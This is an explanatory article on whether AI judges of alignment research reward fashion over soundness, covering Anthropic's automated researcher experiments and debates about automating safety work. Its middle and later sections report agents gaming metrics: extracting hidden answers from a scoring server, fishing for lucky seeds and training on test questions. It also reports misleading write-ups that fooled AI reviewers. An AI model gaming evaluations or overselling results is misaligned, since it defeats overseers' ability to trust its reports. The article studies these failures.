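# Can Automated Evaluators Judge Alignment Research Without Rewarding Fashion?

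## What the evaluators score and what counts as rewarding fashion

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. AI systems now carry out part of this research, and other AI systems often grade the output. An automated evaluator is any AI system or program that assigns a score or preference to a piece of research. Its scores can determine which ideas get computing time and which papers people read. When the scores are used in training, they also shape the research that the next model learns to produce. A good evaluator rewards soundness, which is how well the methods and evidence support the conclusions. A bad one may reward fashionability, which covers features that attract attention at a given time whether or not the research is sound, such as a popular topic, current jargon or a polished and upbeat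 presentation.

The problem has become pressing because AI systems write research faster than people can read it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of AI agents (models that plan and act over many steps with little supervision) were told to make progress on a topic or a whole field. Within a few weeks they had produced notes, paper drafts, proofs and code that the experimenters expected to spend months reviewing. In alignment research specifically, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of the company's Claude model together did 800 hours of research over five days, and suggests that the field's bottleneck could move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

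Human reviewers have little spare capacity. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice the previous year's number, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that arXiv, the largest preprint server, has capped individual submissions.

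### Empirical and conceptual research

Some alignment research is much easier to grade than the rest. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) defines empirical alignment research as designing and running experiments relevant to alignment, and conceptual alignment research as theoretical or judgement-driven work on what the field should aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. An empirical study might train a language model on insecure computer code and find that the model then misbehaves in other ways. A conceptual study might explain how training could give a model goals that nobody intended.

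Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes empirical from conceptual research by how people can check the work, not by the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as empirical here because physicists could test it with predictions and mathematics. Conceptual research in this sense can't be tested that way when someone has to judge it. People can think and argue about it, but Carlsmith considers the human record of settling questions that way fairly weak. The boundary also moves as models grow more capable, and researchers have been able to run experiments on ideas about deceptive AI that were once pure theory.

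A task is outcome-gradable if someone can measure its success directly, for example by a model's accuracy on data it wasn't trained on. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and experts may reasonably disagree about it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "fuzzy task". Conceptual research is mostly fuzzy, but empirical research has fuzzy parts too, because someone must decide what an experiment implies about systems that don't exist yet.

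### What gets a score, and what gives it

An evaluator may score a proposal, a finished paper, an experimental result or an argument. A proposal describes work that nobody has done, so the evaluator has to guess how it would turn out. The proposals that Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave to AI models in *TASTE* are roughly 280 words long and set out a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach. A finished paper adds evidence, although many studies of AI scoring give the model only the title and abstract. An experimental result can be a single number. With an argument, such as one for why a safety method will stop working on more capable systems, the evaluator can check only the reasoning. Presumably, the less there is to check, the more style can sway the score.

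An AI judge is a language model used to score or compare pieces of work, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one for finished papers. A model writes five independent reviews, and a model acting as a conference's area chair merges them into a single assessment. The developers compared its verdicts with real decisions at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 69%, against 66% for human reviewers. This is good evidence that the judge can predict what conferences accept, but weaker evidence that it can assess soundness, because if conference decisions lean towards fashion, a judge can match them by sharing that bias.

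A rubric grader is an AI judge that gives separate scores for criteria fixed in advance. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), several language models graded 60 AI-written papers on four such criteria. A rubric can score soundness separately, though polish may still raise that score.

A reward model is a model whose scores developers use to train another model. Developers typically train the reward model on many pairs of items, each labeled with the one people preferred, until it tends to give the preferred item the higher score. The second model then produces work, and training strengthens whatever habits scored well, including those that scored well because of the reward model's errors. For example, if the reward model adds half a point for the phrase "scalable oversight", the second model will learn to use the phrase whether or not the research has anything to do with it. An AI judge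 becomes a reward model as soon as developers use its scores in training.

Outcome metrics measure results, so the quality of the write-up doesn't affect the score. Anthropic scored its automated researchers by how far their training methods closed the gap between a weak model and a strong one, on a scale where 0 means no gain and 1 means the whole gap. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used public safety benchmarks for the same purpose. Fashion can still influence what people choose to measure. Deception and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) have public benchmarks because enough researchers cared about them to build some.

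### Pairs, scores and gold labels

In absolute scoring, the evaluator rates one item at a time on a scale. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, asked two models to rate journal articles from 1* to 4*, the scale of the UK's national research assessment, and averaged five runs per article because the same prompt can yield a different score each time. In pairwise scoring, the evaluator picks the better of two items, so it doesn't have to decide what a 3 means. But some models favour an item because of its position, so Baig and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. To compare the two formats on the same pairs, they also had models score proposals singly and counted the higher-scoring proposal in each pair as the preferred one.

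To test an evaluator, someone has to settle which answers count as correct. A gold label is such an answer, usually an expert's preference. Pairwise accuracy is then the share of pairs on which the evaluator picks the item that the label prefers:

pairwise accuracy = pairs where the evaluator picks the preferred item ÷ all pairs

Random guessing scores 50% on average, but luck can shift the score a lot on a small test. On 100 pairs, guessing will score between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time.

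The number is only as meaningful as the labels behind it. Baig and colleagues argue that human judgement has to stand in for the truth on the work that is hardest to verify, and that humans often disagree. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels soundness specifically. It reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from conference submissions and attaches the soundness sub-scores that reviewers gave separately from any overall verdict. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, instead uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations. Its creators suspect that this is a flawed proxy. Citations follow attention, so a judge could do well on such a test largely by recognising what is fashionable.

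### Topic, wording and presentation

The three components of fashionability are topic, wording and presentation. Wording includes terms that mark the writer as up to date. Presentation includes a catchy name for the method, a confident tone and a cheerful way of reporting a failure. The two abstracts below are invented.

> **Finding stray file changes by coding agents.** AI coding agents sometimes change files that have nothing to do with their task. We trained a small classifier on 2,000 labelled logs to find runs where this happened. On 400 new logs from the same agent, it found 71% of these runs and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. On logs from a second agent, it did no better than guessing.

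*CoT-Sentinel: Towards Scalable Oversight of Frontier Agents* presents a lightweight chain-of-thought monitor, trained on 2,000 labelled traces, that detects reward hacking in frontier coding agents. On 400 held-out in-distribution traces, the monitor has 71% recall at a 12% false-positive rate. It performs at chance level when transferred to other agents, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

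Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task properly. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and scalable oversight is the supervision of AI work that people cannot easily check themselves. The two studies have the same design, amount of data, hit rate and failure on a second agent. One abstract is about stray file edits and uses the phrase "found 71%", while the other is about reward hacking, uses "71% recall" and presents the failure as an exciting direction. If the labels are equally reliable and the two problems matter equally for safety, an evaluator that judged only soundness and importance would give both abstracts the same score.

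There is reason to doubt that real evaluators judge content independently of presentation. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points to experiments in which rhetorical revisions changed AI reviewers' scores while the content stayed the same. Polish is also a poor guide to the substance of AI-written work. In the blinded expert reviews of *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI-written proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

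### Popular because important

The invented example assumes, questionably, that the two problems matter equally. Many alignment researchers would say that reward hacking matters more than stray file edits, and they may well be right. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, according to company documentation cited by Bowkis and colleagues. Researchers who take up the topic because of results like that are responding to evidence. A high average score for papers on reward hacking would therefore do very little to show that an evaluator rewards fashion, since it may be tracking importance. Thelwall found that AI scores for journal articles differed by topic, but similarly cautions that experts may also rate work on some topics more highly or think those topics more important.

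The way out is to ask what would happen to the score if only the fashionable features changed. Fashion bias is the change in an evaluator's score when fashionability changes and soundness and importance do not:

fashion bias = score of the fashionable version − score of the plain version

This definition is counterfactual because it compares the score an item received with the score the same item would have received if it were less fashionable. The comparison is fairly easy to make for wording and presentation, because an editor can rewrite a paper without changing its claims. It is harder for topic, because changing a study of file edits into a study of reward hacking makes it a different study. A test therefore has to find topics of equal importance, and people will disagree about which topics are equally important.

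The definition also separates fashion bias from general leniency. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents reviewing their own papers were too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that human experts rejected outright. But a judge that adds the same half point to every score has zero fashion bias, because the half point cancels in the subtraction.

Thelwall uses a different definition, on which bias is a systematic deviation from the "correct" score, and the correct score may be the average or most common one from a large group of experts. This is practical, since expert scores exist and counterfactual papers have to be made. It goes wrong when the experts follow fashion themselves. Suppose a panel scores the two invented abstracts from 1 to 5, and two AI judges do the same:

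| | Plain abstract | Fashionable abstract | Deviation from the panel on the fashionable abstract | Fashion bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 3.0 | 3.6 | – | 0.6 |
| Judge A | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Judge B | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.6 | 0 |

Judge A has learned the panel's taste, so it counts as unbiased under the expert-average definition. Judge B correctly ignores fashion, so it appears biased against the second abstract. Pairwise accuracy has the same flaw if the gold labels come from the same panel, because Judge A matches the panel's label for this pair while Judge B can only guess.

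Shared errors of this kind are common in the history of science. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. An automated evaluator trained to match the average physicist of 1880 would have marked down doubts about the aether, and comparing its judgments with those of experts at the time would not have exposed the error.

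Under the counterfactual definition, giving credit for polished prose is fashion bias even if it improves a judge's average accuracy. Such credit could help a judge that cannot check the experiments, because a careful researcher may also write carefully. The label is deserved once anyone optimises against the score, because a model in training can improve its prose far more easily than its experiments, and as it does so, polish stops being evidence of careful research.

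## Why plans to automate alignment research depend on the judge

The plan to hand alignment research to AI predates the models that can carry it out. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that people only have to build a "minimal viable product", an automated researcher that helps with the rest of alignment, rather than solve it once and for all. OpenAI set up a team to pursue this plan the next year. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever gave the team four years to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

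Leike now works at Anthropic, where parts of the plan are routine. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that Claude writes almost all of the research code there and does most of the reading of transcripts, the logs of what a model did during a test.

The main argument for automating alignment research is speed. If AI systems accelerate the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans, Carlsmith expects the humans to run out of time. Carlsmith adds that a human-level automated researcher can't be harder to build safely than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence could start with the researcher.

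Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe the plan as a repeating cycle. Many copies of the current agent, Agent N, work with human researchers on how to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2, so a mistake in one round can damage every later one. The assessment of Agent N+1 therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to check its research well enough to trust the next assessment.

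### Where someone has to judge

In the sketch that Bowkis and colleagues give, people do most of the difficult judging at first, and agents take over more of it later:

| Point in the cycle | What someone must judge | Early automation | Later automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions | Is this line of work worth pursuing? | People | Agents propose, people allocate resources |
| Designing tests | Does the test capture the property that matters? | People set targets, agents settle details | Agents also invent metrics |
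| Reading results | What do the results imply about the next model? | People | Increasingly agents, with people reviewing |
| Combining evidence | Does it all add up to a case for deployment? | People | Increasingly agents, with people reviewing |

Even the early agents make more decisions than the table shows. An agent that searches for dangerous behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret an ambiguous log. By the later stage, people are like a funding body that reads the output of its grants. Training adds another judgement, because developers need a signal for which research outputs to reinforce. Developers will probably use automated evaluators at several of these points.

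In April 2026 Leike wrote that most alignment research "requires research taste when evaluating". *Alignment is not solved* concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its research on overseeing AI work targeted them. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the company has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have nothing to improve.

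Leike suggests several ways to manage without good taste. Developers could write a rubric, optimise against it and refine it until it becomes hard to game. They could also let agents try many ideas, including dull ones, then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting. These methods would help, but they shift most of the judging to other steps, since someone still has to write the rubric and decide which findings are interesting. Replication only shows that a result is repeatable, not that the test measured the right thing.

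### Why training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss

The argument of Bowkis and colleagues starts from the safety assessment and doesn't depend on agents scheming. The assessment has to show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that when assessments put the risk at 1%, things go wrong about 1% of the time. Producing one involves fuzzy tasks, some of which are also hard to supervise. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy because nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture contain a bus, but it is easy to supervise because people recognise buses reliably. On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgement is systematically wrong, so asking more people may only repeat the mistake.

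One such task is deciding what a measurement means. Developers can't put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how far the results carry over. Another such task is combining pieces of evidence whose flaws may be related.

Human researchers also make errors on these tasks, but training an agent on reviewers' approval makes its remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's first hundred papers contain 50 conspicuous errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 50 and miss 50. Suppose training then penalises the errors they caught, which removes 90% of the conspicuous errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The next hundred papers contain 5 conspicuous errors and 45 subtle ones,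 of which reviewers find about 9 and miss about 41. The work appears to have improved more than fivefold by the reviewers' count, although the number of errors they miss has fallen by less than a fifth.

These invented figures are favorable to the agent because they leave out the possibility that training teaches it to turn a conspicuous error into a subtle one. They also hold the number of papers fixed. An agent that wrote ten times as many would get 410 errors past the reviewers even if they kept up their standards under the extra load, and Bowkis and colleagues expect that they might not.

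Reviewers may also miss some AI errors because they don't think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer would be unlikely to check for it. In the future, a solution for superintelligence might rest on concepts that people can't understand at all, and then they couldn't find the mistake however carefully they looked.

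Misleading write-ups can fool AI judges. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both since replaced. When asked to review another copy's work critically, the models gave a reasonable picture in simple cases. In harder cases, a misleading write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the instructions named the exact kind of cheating involved. The reviewers' ratings could also be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated and exaggerated accomplished less but looked better. This is one person's report, not a controlled experiment, but it is direct evidence that presentation can sway AI judges on research tasks. The researcher saw about a 70% chance that such behaviour would be greatly reduced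 within a year, but expected it to persist on work that is very hard to check.

In a forum discussion, Dai worries about what happens after developers fix the overselling. People notice it now because it spoils even fairly easy tasks. An agent that tries hard but makes innocent mistakes on difficult alignment problems would give less warning, because its solutions would look good to both people and other AIs.

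### Ten papers that share one assumption

Even sound papers can together support a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may assume the persona selection model, which is roughly the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has absorbed from its data. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers can fail for the same reason.

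Invented numbers show how much this matters. Before reading the papers, a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. If the theory is right, a safe model is three times as likely as a scheming one to pass each paper's test. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes as easily as a safe one. The researcher gives the theory a 90% chance of being right. The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier a safe model is than a scheming one to pass all *n* tests:

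strength, treating the papers as independent = 3ⁿ

strength, allowing for the shared theory = 1 ÷ (0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ + 0.1)

Dividing the initial odds of scheming, 1 to 4, by the strength gives the new odds:

| Papers | Chance of scheming, treating papers as independent | Chance of scheming, allowing for the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
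| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

With ten papers, the risk is 1 in 41, but the researcher who ignores the papers' reliance on a shared theory believes it is about 1 in 236,000. Ninety more papers would barely reduce the risk, because the strength of the combined evidence can't exceed 10 as long as there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong.

Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are unknown and can appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at the same time. An agent could pick a few key papers so that people have fewer links to work out, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most.

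They also note that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its systematic biases. They don't discuss a judge that favours one paradigm, but we can reasonably infer that such a judge would make the correlation worse. Suppose a judge has to choose ten papers from a large pool. A neutral judge might choose five that rely on the persona theory and five that each rely on a different assumption with the same 90% chance of being right. On the numbers above, the risk then falls to about 1 in 3,800. A judge that favours the persona theory chooses ten papers that rely on it, and the risk stays at 1 in 41, although each paper may be as sound as the ones it displaced.

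The same judge would tend to mark down papers that question the theory, which are the ones that could show that 90% is too generous. If developers also trained agents on the judge's scores, the agents would write fewer such papers. A later reader would find broad agreement in the literature and might well take it for strong evidence.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely if developers solve the problem of evaluation, deal with scheming and invest enough time and resources. Carlsmith bases this optimism on how people evaluate different kinds of work. In some fields, including much of capabilities research (work to make AI more capable), they mostly check whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data.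 Scientists still have a good record of answering these questions because they can test a hypothesis's predictions. Carlsmith puts empirical alignment research in this group.

Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the problem. A firm that wants AI to find cancer treatments or design products has to stop it from flattering its evaluators or cheating on its tasks, and the solutions may carry over to alignment. Carlsmith is only partly reassured, because mistakes in those fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment, and the solutions may come too late.

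The second part of the argument is that automated empirical work could make conceptual work easier to judge. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on the evaluation methods themselves. They could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that people can grade, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems nobody can grade. They could also study the model's internal workings. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, because it examines both the research and the system that produced it. People often judge colleagues' work this way too. A scientist who knows that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer doesn't have to check every line.

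The physics example has a gap. A model that has learned to do good research and a model that has learned what graders like will both score well wherever people can grade, and they will differ only where people can't. Omissions are also a problem, because a reader can check a judge's claim that a paper overlooks an important idea but has little to check when the judge reports no omissions. Capabilities researchers face the same difficulty, but in their work a bad judgement eventually lowers performance, which someone can measure.

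### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

Griffin discusses that difference in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note first written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute. Griffin describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly, but the patient may die if the drug fails. An experiment in a petri dish is safe, but it may not predict the drug's effect in a person.

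Capabilities research gets fairly safe and fairly direct feedback. A research idea is hard to judge, but eventually it either improves benchmark scores or doesn't. Similarly, a document about company culture is hard to grade on its own, but the company can watch its profits. The direct test of an alignment method for superintelligence would be to deploy the system and see whether a catastrophe follows. One safe alternative is to ask whether the research looks good to human evaluators, but Griffin doubts that optimising for this would be wise.

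An AI judge's bias toward fashionable ideas could last much longer in alignment research than in capabilities research. If the judge overrates a popular model architecture, disappointing results will eventually expose the mistake. If it overrates a popular theory of scheming, there may never be a result that corrects the mistake, or that result may come only after deployment.

### Where the two sides disagree

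The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise draws partly on Carlsmith's essay, and the two positions overlap a good deal. Neither rests its main argument about evaluation on scheming. Both treat the final safety assessment as a matter of judgement, and Carlsmith describes a safety case as at least partly a conceptual project. There is also little dispute about work with measurable results. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced known failures such as deception, cite Bowkis and colleagues when they call such work "comparatively safe to automate", on the grounds that an objective benchmark and not a fallible human decides whether a fix works. (A language model grades some of those benchmarks, so the judge hasn't gone away entirely.)

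The main disagreement is about how well experiments can correct mistaken interpretations. Carlsmith expects a wrong interpretation to make predictions that fail. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the most important predictions are about a model nobody can safely test. Who is right probably depends on how big the step is from Agent N to Agent N+1. If it is small, most findings should still hold, and researchers can check many of the rest. If it is large, new abilities could invalidate a whole group of findings at once.

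*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that a person can still read a current system's transcript and see directly whether something went wrong. Both sides expect things to go fairly well under those conditions, so success with today's models doesn't show which side is right.

They also differ on how far anyone can separate judgement from the rest of the work. Leike estimates that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. A reader commenting on the essay objects that such decisions run through everything, including how to structure code, what to plot and which patterns to flag, so checking them all is impractical. Most of these small choices arguably matter little, and for now people can read the important results and tell agents to stop repeating a mistake. But even decisions that take little time can determine the outcome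 if the errors all lean the same way, because errors from a shared taste don't cancel out over many papers as random ones tend to.

Readers who know that some AI-written research is bad may trust all of it less, so a million AI papers might persuade them no more than a few thousand human ones. The plan would then waste effort more often than it caused a disaster. That is plausible, but trusting every paper less is a poor defence against an assumption the papers share. Suppose the reader of the ten persona papers treats each test as making a safe model only 1.5 times as likely, rather than the reported three times. If this reader still counts the papers as independent, the risk appears to be 1 in 232, when it is at least 1 in 41. With a hundred papers, the discount makes no practical difference.

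Carlsmith's optimism is therefore most convincing for work whose results can fail before deployment. The objections are strongest for tasks that involve choosing, interpreting or combining results, which would make up much of the AI judges' work.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could narrow the disagreement. One would use tasks that specialists judge well and other people judge badly, to see which methods help the non-specialists. Another would use research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the outcome but the model doesn't. In a third, one team would have an agent hide errors in a set of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. The TASTE benchmark of Baig and colleagues tests more narrowly whether AI models pick the safety proposals that experienced researchers prefer.

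## Anthropic's automated researchers, scored by measured results

In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two large experiments that scored AI agents' research with outcome metrics. The agents did well, but some raised their scores without solving the problem, and many pursued the same few ideas.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

The April agents worked on a problem that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model labels the training data for a larger, stronger one. Some of the labels are wrong, as some human judgements of a very capable system would be. The strong model may copy the mistakes, or it may draw on its earlier training and do better than the weak model.

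To measure success, Burns and colleagues compare the accuracy of the weak teacher, of the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and of the same strong model trained on correct labels. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the possible improvement that the weak labels achieve:

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

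Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If training on the teacher's labels brings the strong model to 75%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. In the 2023 experiments, simply training GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap when the task was predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

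In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents a preference task of that harder kind. Two members of the team first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its model's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR.

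The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the agents. The two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents put in far more hours and could submit as often as they liked. These advantages probably don't explain most of the difference, because the agents' best method also did well on new data.

The server received only the agents' predictions and scored them against hidden labels. Renaming a method or calling it a breakthrough in scalable oversight would not have changed the predictions, so wording and presentation couldn't bias the score toward fashionable work. Agents also couldn't gain from a popular topic, because they all worked on the same problem.

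Measured results can also show which ideas only sound good. In an early trial, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments. Many seemed principled but didn't work, and agents that started from this pool made much less progress. In the main experiment, a method with the impressive name "Epiplexity" scored 0.62. It based how much to trust each label on how much the strong model's error on that example fell during training. A simpler method scored 0.68 by training first on the labels the teacher was most confident in, then on all of them.

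### Shortcuts, lucky seeds and leaked answers

Anything that improves the predictions raises the PGR, even if it has nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues also built a mathematics task in which the model had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. One agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and used that answer. On a similar coding task, an agent inferred which solutions came from the same AI model and which of those groups were more often correct. Agents also ran the code against tests and read off the results.

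Luck can raise the score too. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. If a method's PGR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.10 above the method's average, although the method hasn't improved. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, used the highest-scoring model to train the next generation, then repeated the process.

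Some agents extracted answers from the server. They changed their prediction on one test question, resubmitted and checked whether the PGR went up. Since each question had only two possible answers, this revealed the correct one. The agents used this method on the five questions they were least sure about. A limit on submissions prevented this only when it was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

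The team had tried to remove exploitable patterns from the data, but nobody on it had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries involved. *PostTrainBench* (2026) reports cruder cheating by agents that had to improve a language model's score on a benchmark. Some agents trained the model on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that someone else had already trained.

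Outcome metrics therefore have biases too, but these are usually easier to expose than a judge's bias toward jargon, because researchers can rerun the method on fresh data. This check requires entirely new datasets, which Wen and colleagues recommend using. Their own tests included harder or differently sourced questions, but in mathematics and coding the shortcuts worked on those as well.

### New datasets and a production model

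The agents' best method passed that test fairly well. With its settings adjusted but its design unchanged, it reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, using Anthropic's own training systems, the evaluation score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method needed the untrained model to show clear preferences between pairs of replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels.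 Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the preferences was too simple. They tried only one idea, so the result doesn't show much about whether the others would work. Still, a method can reach a high PGR without cheating and be of no use on the model that developers care about.

### Entropy collapse

Wen and colleagues also tracked how varied the agents' ideas were. They had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices:

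entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. The entropy is 3.2 bits if nine agents work in nine different families, 1.4 bits if six choose self-training and the other three each choose a different family, and zero if all nine choose the same one.

Agents that chose their own starting points quickly concentrated on a few families, a pattern that Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse. These agents' final PGR was almost triple the human baseline, so a little under 0.7. The agents that reached 0.97 had each received a different starting direction, which prevented the collapse. One direction was to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight. The directions were deliberately vague. The pool of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance again leaned heavily towards self-training.

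The agents herded even though no judge was assessing style. They were copies of one model and presumably found the same ideas plausible. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation for the behavior of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents that had to turn a raw language model into a general assistant. Within an hour, all four were building on the same public collection of worked reasoning. They later tried alternatives, which scored lower, and dropped them.

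The agents' choice worked well. After 104 hours, their model scored 48.2 on tests that the agents didn't know existed, compared with 47.9 for the version released by the model's developer. Agents, like human researchers, may converge on an idea because it is good, but the concern is that they might settle on it before giving the others a fair trial. Zhou and colleagues consider the small number of ideas tried the clearest limit on what the agents could do.

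Convergence did more harm in the experiments in *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where an AI agent repeatedly edited a training program and kept each edit that improved a score. Over 500 rounds, the text of the edits stayed as varied as ever, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%. By round 300, the score had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as performance on independent tests.

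He and his colleagues then steered the agent towards neglected kinds of change and blocked near-repeats of earlier edits. They also restored an older version of the program whenever the score rose too far above the result of an independent test. Together these measures reduced the loss of variety by 69% and brought the score much closer to the independent results, with little or no loss of speed.

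### Ten known failures

The August study by Chen and colleagues applied measured scoring to more familiar alignment work. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. They had up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents wrote a short paper about every method before training, but the score was based on the trained model.

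Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* values and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so agents couldn't win by specialising in the easiest one.

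| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape the content | 60% |
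| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

A model can look safer simply because it has become less capable, so Chen and colleagues also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse on any of these. This check could catch a collapse, but on instruction-following it would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made instruction-following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues accordingly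 write that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues report that the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human proposal.

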